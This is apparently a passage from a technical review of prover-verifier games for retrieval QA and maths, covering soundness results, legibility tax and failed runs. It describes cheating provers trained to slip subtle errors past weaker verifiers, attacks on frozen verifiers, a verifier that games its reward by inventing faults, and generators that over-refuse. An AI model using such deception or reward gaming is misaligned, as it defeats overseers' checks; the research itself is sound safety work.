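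| Questions | Model | Accuracy, full text | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | Llama 1B | 31 / 74 / 72 | 98 / 99 / 99 | 89 / 84 / 96 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Llama 3B | 48 / 79 / 80 | 98 / 99 / 97 | 83 / 78 / 97 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Qwen 4B | 46 / 81 / 80 | 97 / 99 / 95 | 92 / 84 / 98 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 1B | 51 / 80 / 83 | 93 / 98 / 90 | 35 / 26 / 90 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3B | 61 / 84 / 86 | 94 / 99 / 94 | 51 / 28 / 92 |
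| HotpotQA | Qwen 4B | 44 / 84 / 86 | 94 / 99 / 93 | 39 / 24 / 92 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 1B | 27 / 59 / 57 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 95 / 91 / 91 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3B | 43 / 60 / 63 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 62 / 95 / 93 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 4B | 37 / 62 / 62 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 91 / 92 / 85 |

The effect was by far the largest on HotpotQA. Training with the provers raised soundness from 35–51% to 90–92%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 24–28%. This is probably because HotpotQA has no unanswerable questions, so ordinary fine-tuning gives the model practice only in answering. The written instruction to reject was not enough to prevent this. Completeness was lower with the provers (90–94%) than after ordinary fine-tuning (98–99%), but accuracy on full texts was slightly higher.

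On SQuAD2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78–84% after ordinary fine-tuning to 96–98% with the provers. On TriviaQA, the game gave the same soundness as ordinary fine-tuning for one model and lower soundness for the other two. It improved only the 3-billion-parameter Llama over its untrained version and made the other two models worse than theirs. The game therefore helped most where the ordinary training data contained no examples of when to abstain.

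A cheat that adapts may not be necessary. HotpotQA marks the sentences that support each answer, so a researcher could delete them automatically, label the result "Reject" and add it to ordinary fine-tuning. Deiseroth and colleagues made similar texts to train their retriever, but didn't train a comparison generator on them. Their baseline lacks both the helper's texts and the cheat's. The results show that the whole procedure can teach a model to abstain without anyone writing unanswerable questions, but not how much of this comes from the cheat adapting.

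The models did become less dependent on memory. Before training, hiding almost all of a SQuAD2.0 text made the right answer more probable than hiding about half of it in the cheat's way. With almost all the text hidden, the misleading remnants were gone and the model fell back on what it had memorised. After training, this rise disappeared. The helper's texts also kept the real evidence more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. In one HotpotQA example that needed two supporting sentences, AtMan's scores picked out neither sentence before training, one after ordinary fine-tuning and both after the game. This is consistent with the other results, but a single example can't show how common it is.

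Soundness alone wouldn't reveal such a change, because a correct answer from memory counts as a success against the cheating prover. The scoring is also lenient with long answers. For each token after the first, Deiseroth and colleagues gave the model the correct earlier tokens and checked only whether it predicted the next one. A model writing unaided would have to continue from its own tokens, including any wrong ones.

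The extra time per training step depends on the size of the parts being searched. On SQuAD2.0, an ordinary step took 6 seconds for the smallest model and 13 for the largest. Searching over sentences added 3 and 8 seconds respectively, and searching over tokens added 22 and 68. Final accuracy, completeness and soundness were similar with either method, so sentences seem the better choice.

### The explained information fraction

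Completeness is low when a question is hard for the model, even if the helper picks perfect evidence. Deiseroth and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't blame the evidence for the model's ignorance. Their explained information fraction (EIF) compares the information that the helper's evidence is guaranteed to carry with the information in the model's ordinary answers:

EIF = (1 − *H*(guaranteed precision)) / (1 − *H*(*C*))

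*C* is the model's accuracy on full texts, and *H* is the entropy of a two-way choice. The guaranteed precision comes from Theorem 2.11, assuming κ and α are both about 1. With completeness and soundness both at 90%, the guarantee is again 0.28 bits. If *C* is also 90%, the ordinary answers carry 0.53 bits, so the fraction is 0.52.

The denominator suits a choice between two equally common classes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, but not open questions. Before training, the smallest model answered 51% of HotpotQA questions correctly, which is far better than chance when thousands of answers are possible. Yet the formula would assign almost no information to that accuracy, and 0.16 bits to the model's lower accuracy of 27% on TriviaQA.

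The version in the results avoids this problem by counting only questions that the model got right with the full text. *C* is then 1, the denominator is also 1, and:

conditional EIF = 1 − *H*(*e*), where *e* = *c* + *s* / (1 − *c* + *s*)

Here *c* and *s* are the completeness and soundness errors on those questions. The condition leaves out every question that the model got wrong with the full text. After training with the provers, these made up 37–43% of TriviaQA and 14–17% of HotpotQA. They are important for measuring how often the model makes things up, because it fails on them even without an adversary.

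Measuring soundness only on questions the model can answer also means that the set of questions changes between comparisons. Before training, the smallest model's soundness on TriviaQA was 95%, measured on the 27% of questions it could answer. After training, it was 91%, measured on 57% of the questions. The newly included questions may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the model became easier to mislead. A change in the questions could also explain gains in soundness, though a gain as large as the one on HotpotQA is hard to explain this way.

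The reported conditional EIFs favour the game more than the completeness and soundness figures do. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the paper reports a conditional EIF of 0.17 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.55 after the game, but the formula gives 0.55 and 0.44 when applied to the reported completeness and soundness, which reverses the order. For the smallest Llama on TriviaQA, completeness and soundness are 99% and 91% after both kinds of training, so the formula gives 0.55 for both, but the paper reports 0.03 and 0.29. Rounding can't account for gaps this large. The completeness and soundness figures are easier to interpret and deserve more weight.

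A more basic problem with calling the fraction a guarantee is that the theorem needs inputs from two classes, and here they all come from one. Deiseroth and colleagues treat the right answer as one class and every other output as the other, so the correct class for every question is "the right answer". This leaves no uncertainty about the class for the evidence to remove. A proper two-class version would pair texts with proposed answers and have the verifier classify each answer as supported by its text or not.

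### Training the retriever on the provers' texts

The masked texts can also help train the retriever to recognize useful documents. When the helper removes distractions from a text, the result is an additional good example. The cheat removes the evidence, leaving a near miss that covers the same subject in almost the same words but no longer answers the question.

Deiseroth and colleagues substituted such texts for some of the usual training examples. The share of questions for which the retriever ranked the right document first rose by 2 to 11 percentage points. However, they had first weakened the retriever by resetting two of its 12 layers, because the original had little room to improve. Two of the three validation sets also used randomly masked texts as wrong documents, so the test partly resembled the new training material. The gain could be smaller for a full-strength retriever searching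 ordinary documents.

### False and misleading documents

The cheating prover can hide text but can't add false statements, so the verifier learns to stay within its sources but not to check whether they are true. If a document wrongly states that the bridge opened in 1942, the trained verifier should still answer "1942", because the text supports it. Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that their system will treat misinformation as proof and pass it on.

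Other researchers use adversaries that supply bad documents. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, tuned a generator and an attacker against each other over several rounds to teach the generator to pick out useful documents from among fabrications. They report that the generator became more robust and outperformed earlier methods. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, applied a similar idea to systems that search several times before answering. A reward model scores the answers, and the method rewrites the surrounding text to lower the score, guided by "text gradients", which are verbal feedback on what to change. The answering model then trains by reinforcement learning to raise the score again. The two steps alternate, moving from easy examples to hard ones, and Ren and colleagues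 report better results under several kinds of noise.

These adversaries are closer to what a deployed system may meet on the open web, but they can forge evidence as well as select it. To recognise a good forgery, the verifier needs other information, such as a second document that disagrees or its own memory of the facts. Training against forgeries therefore pushes the verifier to rely on memory, which Deiseroth and colleagues tried to prevent. The verifier might also learn to recognise forgeries by the attacker's writing style.

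CARL, a method from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compete to Complete*, takes a middle course. Its retriever selects documents from Wikipedia and tries to make the generator miss the right one. The generator tries to raise, and the retriever to lower, the average of:

log P(generator picks the right document from a set that also contains misleading ones)

The retriever also has to find good documents, so one network serves as both helper and cheat, like Chang and colleagues' selector. With a generator of 7 billion parameters, CARL averaged 64.7 over seven datasets, which covered question answering, fact checking, dialogue and filling in facts about entities. ATLAS, which trains the retriever and generator to cooperate, averaged 61.6, and RAAT, an earlier adversarial method, averaged 62.0.

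These scores come from ordinary questions with ordinary retrieved documents, so they don't show how often an attacker could mislead the generator, and CARL has no counterpart to soundness. It is also unclear how adversarial the training was. The objective calls for misleading documents that the retriever ranks highly, but the training procedure uses the documents least similar to the question, which should be the easiest to dismiss. The researchers say they haven't separated the effect of competition from that of cooperation. On three of the four datasets they tracked, performance peaked and then fell slightly as adversarial training continued.

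### Refusing too often

A verifier can also fail by rejecting good evidence. Deiseroth and colleagues warn that their models may become too conservative and refuse questions for which they find no direct support. On HotpotQA, where every question is answerable, the trained models got 83–86% right, so they refused at most 14–17%. But the HotpotQA texts always contain the evidence in a fairly clean form, while a real search also returns irrelevant pages and pages that give the answer only indirectly.

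Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Divide and Cooperate*, met the problem in a system of two cooperating language models. A searcher gathers documents, and a generator answers from them or abstains. Their rewards during training were:

- the searcher earns 1 if the documents are sufficient and the generator doesn't abstain;
- the generator earns 1 if it answers correctly, or if it abstains when the documents are insufficient.

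Documents count as sufficient if at least one contains the exact answer. This is easy to check but crude. If the answer is 1932, for example, a page that mentions 1932 for some other reason would pass.

The generator can become so cautious that it abstains whenever documents are messy. In their theoretical analysis, Park and colleagues add a "sneaky searcher" that supplies sufficient but difficult evidence and wins when the generator abstains. It attacks completeness, whereas the usual cheating prover attacks soundness.

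Their simplest model puts difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator commits first to a threshold *t* and answers whenever the evidence is no harder than *t*. The helpful searcher then sends the easiest evidence and the sneaky searcher the hardest. Insufficient evidence comes in all difficulties equally often. The generator's reward is:

*b* + *w*(1 − *t*), plus *gc* if *t* = 1

Here *w*, *b* and *g* are the weights on insufficient, ordinary and difficult evidence, and *c* is the chance of a right answer from the hardest sufficient evidence. Raising *t* from 0 reduces the generator's reward on insufficient evidence and brings no gain until *t* reaches 1. The generator's reward is therefore highest at *t* = 0 if *w* is greater than *gc*, and at *t* = 1 if *gc* is greater. If *w* = 0.3, *g* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.8, then *gc* is 0.16, so the generator answers from the easiest evidence and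 rejects the rest. Doubling *g* raises *gc* to 0.32, so the generator answers every question, including those with insufficient evidence.

Because of this model's extreme assumptions, the sneaky searcher can correct excessive refusal only by making the generator stop abstaining altogether. In a more general version, with evidence spread over the scale, Park and colleagues prove that the best threshold never falls as the weight on difficult evidence rises, and it can settle between the two extremes. The practical lesson is that training needs enough difficult but answerable examples to offset those with insufficient evidence, and the difficult examples help only if the generator can learn to answer them.

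Park and colleagues imitated a sneaky searcher by adding irrelevant documents to sufficient ones, rather than training one. Without these additions, the generator answered less often during training when it should have, and the exact-match score of a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over seven sets of questions, fell from 39.8 to 39.2. The change in behaviour supports their explanation, but the effect on final accuracy was small and varied between datasets. They switched abstention off for these tests, so refusal could affect the scores only through what the generator had learned in training.

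Park and colleagues also forced the generator to answer the questions on which it had abstained. It got 22% of them right, compared with 61% of the questions it had chosen to answer. The generator was therefore abstaining on harder questions, but it also gave up some correct answers. Whether it abstained too often depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is much greater for a question about a drug dose than for a trivia question.

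## Experiments with language models whose solutions a smaller model grades

Checkability training aims to make a strong model's solutions legible, so that a person or a weaker model can easily judge whether they are correct. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2024. The provers write full solutions to maths problems, and a much smaller language model, the verifier, grades them. In the document experiments, the provers could only hide text, and the verifier wrote the answers.

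Training for right answers alone can make solutions less legible. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model on grade-school word problems with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

### One round of training

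Kirchner and colleagues used problems from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems, and another 100,000 that ChatGPT generated. They gave half to the provers and half to the verifier, so the two never trained on the same problem. A program marked a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one, regardless of the reasoning.

One large model from the GPT-4 family played both provers and was prompted to explain every step in detail. For the cheating role, the prompt also included a "dishonest mode" with instructions to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and a warning that too obvious a flaw would receive negative feedback. The verifier in the main run was a model from the same family whose initial training took about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

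Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier restarts from its original weights and trains on solutions from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The large model also restarts from its original weights. For each problem, it gets the helpful or the cheating role at random.
3. It writes a batch of solutions, the verifier scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the better-rewarded solutions more likely.
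4. The round ends when the cheating prover's wrong solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's right ones. The new solutions then join the verifier's training data for the next round.

The verifier's training data contain equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each earlier round, so the round a solution came from doesn't help the verifier predict whether it is right. But most right solutions are written in the helpful role and most wrong ones in the cheating role, so the verifier could still learn to grade solutions by features that reveal the role.

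The verifier gives each solution a score *V*, which can be any number. It learns by comparing a right and a wrong solution to the same problem:

loss = −log σ(*V*(right) − *V*(wrong)) + λ*V*²

Here σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the right solution scores 1.5 and the wrong one 0.5, σ is 0.73 and the first term is 0.31. With the scores swapped, it would be 1.31. The first term depends only on the difference, so the small λ term is there to keep the scores centred on zero. (The paper omits the minus sign while describing the expression as something to minimise. Taken literally, that would teach the verifier to prefer wrong solutions.)

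### The reward in each role

Kirchner and colleagues call their main reward "signed relative convincingness". For each problem and role, they subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score to get *V*′. The reward is then:

- *V*′ if *V*′ is above zero and the solution fits the role;
- −*V*′ if *V*′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role;
- −1 if *V*′ is zero or less, whether or not the solution fits.

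A solution fits the helpful role if its answer is right and the cheating role if its answer is wrong. Suppose the four solutions in a batch score 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The table shows what each solution would earn in each role.

| Score | *V*′ | Final answer | Reward as helper | Reward as cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | right | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | wrong | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | right | −1 | −1 |
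| −1 | −1.5 | wrong | −1 | −1 |

The first solution is correct and convincing, so the helper gains 1.5 and the cheat loses 1.5. The third is also correct, but the helper loses 1 for it, more than the 0.5 it loses for the second solution, which is wrong but fairly convincing. The reward therefore breaks the first condition of Theorem 1, that a solution that fits the prover's role must always receive a higher reward than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues broke this condition deliberately, to make the provers prioritize convincing the verifier.

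### Changes over the rounds

Within each round, both provers became steadily more convincing. The helpful prover's accuracy rose at first but fell towards the end, possibly because it shares its weights with the cheating prover, which is trained to give wrong solutions. In the first few rounds, the cheating prover eventually found wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

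From one round to the next, the helper became more accurate and the cheat needed more training steps to succeed. The provers restart every round, so these changes don't carry over from earlier prover training. They could come from the verifier's broader training data. The helper could also have improved because the rounds got longer, since each round lasts until the cheat succeeds. But Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference when they fixed the length of the rounds, which makes the verifier's data the more likely explanation.

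The cheating prover's mistakes also became harder to see. In one problem, John takes three exams in three hours. The first takes 45 minutes and the second takes twice as long, so 45 minutes are left for the third. In a solution from late in round 0, the cheating prover claims that 45 + 90 = 110, that three hours are 150 minutes and that 150 − 110 = 33. In a problem from late in round 3, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The prover's only mistake is to give 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pay $100 instead of $75.

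To check this more widely, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how valid small parts of the cheating prover's solutions were. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The solutions now had fewer flaws, but GPT-4 could still find them.

### Attacks by separately trained cheats

A cheat that shares weights with the helper may be a weak opponent. Perhaps it needed more steps in later rounds only because the helper's training was getting in its way. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new provers on the cheating task alone, against frozen verifiers from each of five rounds. They used three rewards:

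- the main reward, for the cheating role only;
- a stricter reward, which pays the verifier's score for wrong solutions and a fixed penalty for right ones;
- the verifier's score alone, whether the solution is right or wrong.

With the first two rewards, an attack counted as successful if 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high on average as the helper's right ones. With the third, it counted as successful if the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%, since this meant that training the attacker to raise the verifier's score had made it less accurate.

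The attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds. The most robust verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, and after round 0 no attack on them succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Attackers trained on the main reward or on the score alone could exploit verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until round 4. The helper whose solutions people later judged had trained against a verifier of this smaller size, so the best evidence of robustness and the evidence of legibility to people come from verifiers of different sizes.

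Kirchner and colleagues write that their attacks are "far from complete" and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every cheat in the model family. They suggest adding common attacks from the security literature, including ones that use the verifier's weights. Anil and colleagues used a similar attack, optimising individual messages against a frozen verifier.

The success criteria also make it hard for an attack to count as successful, because they depend on averages. An attack can fool the verifier on a substantial minority of problems and still count as a failure. For example, an attacker trained on the score alone could exploit the verifier on half the problems, stay 50% accurate and be counted as having failed. The results are best read as estimates of how much training it takes to break a verifier thoroughly, and that amount did rise. They don't measure the share of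 wrong solutions that a verifier would accept, which is what soundness means in the rest of this field.

### Balanced best-of-*n*

Verifiers are often used to pick the best of several solutions. In a best-of-*n* test, a prover writes *n* solutions to a problem, and the researcher checks whether the one the verifier scores highest is right. The result depends partly on the prover. If 90% of the prover's solutions are right, a verifier that picks at random is right 90% of the time.

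Kirchner and colleagues removed this effect by giving the verifier *n*/2 right and *n*/2 wrong solutions to each problem, so that choosing at random scores 50% for any *n*. They drew up to 2,560 solutions per problem from the helper and left out problems with too few right or wrong solutions.

Raising *n* makes the test harder because it adds wrong solutions, any of which could mislead the verifier. Suppose one wrong solution in 100 contains a trick that makes the verifier score it above every right solution. With *n* = 2, there is one wrong solution, so the trick misleads the verifier 1% of the time. With *n* = 200, there are 100 wrong solutions, and the chance that at least one contains the trick is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A rare weakness that hardly affects average accuracy can therefore make the verifier fail often when *n* is large.

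The verifiers did better on this test in later rounds. This adds to the attack results because the wrong solutions here are the helper's own mistakes, the kind a verifier would mostly see if nobody were trying to deceive it. However, each verifier graded the helper from its own round, so some of the gain could come from later helpers making mistakes that are easier to spot. Having every verifier grade the same set of solutions would separate this effect from improvement in the verifiers.

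### The legibility tax

The helper became more accurate than the model it started from, and its solutions remained about as easy for people to judge. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, read the results as about 60% accuracy for the helper and 80% for the model trained only for right answers. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the helper improved half as much as that model. If both accounts are right, the starting accuracy was roughly 40%.

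Making solutions legible could reduce accuracy less than these experiments suggest. Kirchner and colleagues note that their model had to solve each problem and explain its solution in the same text. A model could instead solve the problem in whatever way works best and then write a separate explanation. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but more legible, though they know of no principled way to choose that point. They took the solutions for their human study from the end of each round, when the helpful prover's accuracy had already started to fall. If it fell because the helpful prover shared weights with the cheating prover, part of the measured loss in accuracy comes from having one model play both roles.

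Kim and Lee repeated the experiment with smaller, openly available models: Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters as the prover and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion as the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Checkability training | 22.3% |
| Correctness-only training | 57.0% |
| Correctness-only training, then a translator | 56.9% |

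Checkability training achieved about a quarter of the gain from correctness-only training, compared with half at OpenAI. The helper's accuracy again fell partway through a round. In round 4, the cheat could no longer match the helper's scores, so Kim and Lee stopped there. Their setup differed from OpenAI's in that they gave the cheat the true answer, changed the verifier's loss and the reinforcement learning method, and used a verifier much closer in size to the prover. The shortfall still appeared, so it isn't specific to OpenAI's models, but its size clearly depends on the setup.

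The last row of the table shows the results of an approach Kirchner and colleagues had proposed, in which a separate model explains the solution. Kim and Lee first trained a solver only to get the right answer. They then trained a second model, the translator, in a prover-verifier game to rewrite the solver's work so that it is easy to check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy.

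It is less clear whether the rewritten solutions are legible, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. One of their examples gives reason for doubt. The problem asks how many books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds, the translator works out 42 and 126, then gives the correct total, 168, without showing the addition. The cheating translator writes essentially the same two steps but answers 126. A verifier can tell which answer is right only by doing the addition itself. Kim and Lee describe the translator's version as getting "straight to the point", but this one example shows that a solution can become shorter without becoming easier to check.

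### Grade-school problems with known answers

Kirchner and colleagues tested the method on one dataset of fairly easy problems with standardised solutions. It needs a known answer to every training problem, both to train the verifier and to check that the helpful prover's solutions are right and the cheating prover's are wrong. This is a serious limitation, because the method is meant for checking work that people can't grade themselves. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to other problems, but they didn't test this.

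Checking only the final answer is also a weak standard. A solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct for both the provers and the verifier, so the verifier never learns directly whether a step is valid. Problems that ask for a proof may have no final answer to check. The method also can't help where people can't explain their conclusions in words, and Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face.

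### Grading single steps

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later kept the cheating prover but had it attack individual steps instead of whole solutions. A "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step from another model's solution to include an error, and a critic then judges the step. The winner earns 1 and the loser −1. Both start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and each first trains for its own role on data built from human-labelled steps.

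The new errors need no human labels. Another model tries to finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the alteration. This test is strict, but it measures whether the step prevents a correct solution rather than whether the step is false. It would therefore miss an error that the model later corrects, and it could count a true but distracting remark as an error.

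Over two rounds of the game, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. Chen and colleagues found that evenly matched opponents helped. Their first generator was weaker than the first critic, and one round of training widened the gap, so they had the improved generator play against the original critic to produce data for the second round.

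*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a similar game. The generator gets a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the grader accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the grader rejects and −1 for a correct step. Half of the solution steps used to train the grader are correct, and the other half are errors from current and past generators, so that the grader can still detect earlier kinds of errors. Kirchner and colleagues similarly mixed in solutions from earlier rounds.

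After training, the grader helps a separate model choose its steps as that model solves a problem. Juneja and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier grader, but the averages in their main results don't match the individual scores. Averaging the five benchmark scores gives gains of 1.8 to 2.9 points over the strongest earlier grader in those results, depending on the model, so the improvement seems real but smaller than reported.

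Neither game includes a helpful prover during training, so neither trains a model to write clearer solutions. Both games produce better graders, but their results provide no evidence about the legibility tax.

### Use by developers

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly reported using checkability training in a released model. OpenAI's announcement mentions no product and describes the results as limited to one dataset. A developer might use the method without reporting it, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody does.

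*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest case in a released model, DeepSeek's system for writing mathematical proofs. A generator writes proofs and a verifier grades them as 0, 0.5 or 1. The two improve in turn. As the generator gets better, it writes proofs whose flaws the verifier misses, and those proofs become new training data for the verifier.

Proofs have no final answer to compare, so mathematicians graded the first ones. The verifier then found a shortcut of its own, since it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low grade while listing faults that weren't there. Shao and colleagues added a second grader that checks whether the listed faults are real. This also let them label new proofs automatically. The verifier examines a proof many times, and the proof gets a low grade only if the second grader confirms enough of the faults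 the verifier lists. In the last two rounds, automatic labelling replaced human labelling entirely. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

This partly removes the need for known answers, but it is not checkability training. No prover is assigned to write convincing wrong proofs, although a generator rewarded by the verifier will tend to move towards errors the verifier misses. The verifier is also not a weaker model, since each round's generator starts as a copy of it and the final model both writes and checks proofs. Shao and colleagues didn't test whether a smaller model could check the proofs.

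The reasoning of some released models is still hard for weaker models to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off the written reasoning of 12 openly available models at various points, gave the fragments to two much smaller models, and measured how often the smaller models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked 11th on this measure.

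The overall correlation between accuracy and usefulness to the smaller models was a modest −0.39, and Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness. Roytburg and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude in the abstract that the best-performing models rank lowest. They also measured whether correct reasoning helps a weaker model finish a problem, not whether that model can catch a convincing mistake. They left out the leading proprietary models because the developers publish only summaries of those models' reasoning.

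## Ablations and failed runs

Kirchner and colleagues tried alternatives to several choices in checkability training, including the size of the verifier, the reward and the use of one model for both provers. Some of those runs went badly. Most explanations for the failures are still conjectures, because few runs changed only one thing and several obvious controls are missing.

### Verifiers that are too small or too large

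Besides the main run's verifier, with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, Kirchner and colleagues tried smaller and larger ones:

| Verifier's computing power, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | unstable training, a weak helper, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | much the same as the main run |
| equal | an accurate helper, poor legibility, a verifier that gains no robustness in later rounds |

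With the smallest verifier, the prover's solutions became incoherent in the first round. In one problem, Aliya is three years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The problem asks for the father's age, which is 45. The prover's solution begins with a long string of sentences such as "Let us introduce some useful notations", gives 3 × 5 as 190 dollars, and ends with a total of 385 dollars.

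Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this limited may be unable to check solutions at all. The example is consistent with this, since a verifier that can't follow the arithmetic can judge only the style, and may give a high score to filler that sounds like an explanation.

They suggest that the equal-sized verifier is too similar to the prover, which makes the verifier's mistakes easier to predict, so the cheating prover always finds a new one. Legibility may instead be poor because a verifier that can solve the problem itself puts little pressure on the prover to explain.

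Both explanations are conjectures, and Kirchner and colleagues say that badly chosen settings could also be the cause. The main setting they tuned was the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data. They tuned it for the verifier at 1/1,000 and used the same mix for the other sizes.

Training doesn't always fail when the models are the same size, since the critic in Chen and colleagues' game improved against a copy of the same model. But that game had no helpful prover, and Chen and colleagues tested the critic on an ordinary benchmark, not against an attack. Testing an equal-sized verifier from a different model family would help separate the effect of size from the effect of similarity.

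The size ratio may also matter less than whether the verifier can do the task. Kim and Lee saw only limited gains in legibility with a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters, although the prover had 14 times as many. The prover's strength matters even without co-training. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compares a weak verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with a strong one, GPT-4o. Both rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when a more capable model wrote them, and the difference between the two verifiers shrank.

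### Tells and the correctness-gated reward

A verifier can look much better than it is if it can distinguish the provers by their writing style. Suppose that 95% of the helper's solutions and 5% of the cheat's are right. A verifier that accepts everything in the helper's style and rejects everything in the cheat's is right 95% of the time on an equal mixture, without checking any solutions. But it also accepts every mistake the helper makes, and any cheat that copies the helper's style will fool it.

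High accuracy during training therefore proves little, which is one reason Anil and colleagues tested frozen verifiers. The other reason is that a verifier should withstand provers more capable than the ones it trained with.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that tells spoiled their runs with another reward, the correctness-gated reward:

- the verifier's score, if the solution fits the prover's role;
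- −2, which is below practically every score, if it doesn't.

If the verifier is becoming more robust, the cheating prover should need more training steps to succeed in each successive round. With the correctness-gated reward, the number of steps fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5. The cheating prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slower to make them convincing.

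A hypothetical batch shows why, and how the main run's signed reward differs. Early in a round, the cheating prover still solves most problems correctly. Suppose three of its four solutions are right and score 2 each, while the fourth is obviously wrong and scores −1, giving a batch average of 1.25.

| Solution | Score | Correctness-gated reward | Signed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| each of the three right ones | 2 | −2 | −0.75 |
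| the obviously wrong one | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The correctness-gated reward is highest for the obviously wrong solution, so the cheating prover first learns to be wrong in any way it can, and its style may move far from the helpful prover's. The signed reward is lowest for that same solution. It is positive only for wrong solutions that score above the batch average, so the cheating prover has to stay close to what the verifier already accepts.

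This protection depends on the scale of the scores. If the wrong solution scored more than 4 points below the other three, the signed reward would favour it too.

To measure how different the helper's and the cheat's solutions became in style, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell from a solution's text which role wrote it. They repeated this for every 400 steps of prover training. Their measure is the chance that the model correctly sorts a random pair of solutions, one from each role, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

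With the signed reward, accuracy at telling the provers' roles apart came close to 100% by the end of the first round but stayed near 50% throughout the last. With the correctness-gated reward, the roles were easy to tell apart throughout. Kirchner and colleagues hypothesise that once even a tiny model can separate the roles, the verifier no longer learns anything about correctness from the solutions.

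They showed that the tell existed, but not that it caused the poor training. They note that the correctness-gated reward may have needed better settings or more rounds. The figure in the last round could also be low simply because the cheat takes longer to stop writing correct solutions in later rounds, and its correct solutions probably look much like the helper's. A more direct test would have another model rewrite every solution in one style before the verifier sees it. If the correctness-gated reward then worked as well as the signed one, the tell would be the likely cause of the poor training.

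There is some evidence that the verifiers in the main run learned to do more than spot a sign that gives away the prover's role. They improved on the balanced best-of-*n* test, where recognising the role doesn't help because every solution comes from the helper.

### Rewarding only persuasion

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a single prover with no helpful or cheating role, rewarding it with the verifier's score whether its solution was right or wrong. They call this iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

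Each round runs until the prover's accuracy, averaged over the last 80 training steps, drops below 20%. By then, the prover has found wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The researchers collect solutions from all stages of the round, half of them correct, and add them to the verifier's training data for the next round.

The verifiers became harder to exploit in this way. With verifiers that had from 1/10,000 of the prover's computing power up to an equal amount, the prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, though verifiers at 1/1,000 sometimes backslid. Larger verifiers, up to a size of 1/100, needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. Verifiers between 3/1,000 and 1/100 gained the most from the training, while those at 1/1,000 or below and the equal-sized one gained less.

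The gains carried over unevenly to other attacks. Kirchner and colleagues attacked verifiers at 1/1,000 and 3/1,000 with provers trained on the signed and correctness-gated rewards. Later verifiers only sometimes resisted for longer. At 3/1,000, the verifiers also improved on balanced best-of-*n*. There was too little evidence to say that the solutions became easier for people to judge.

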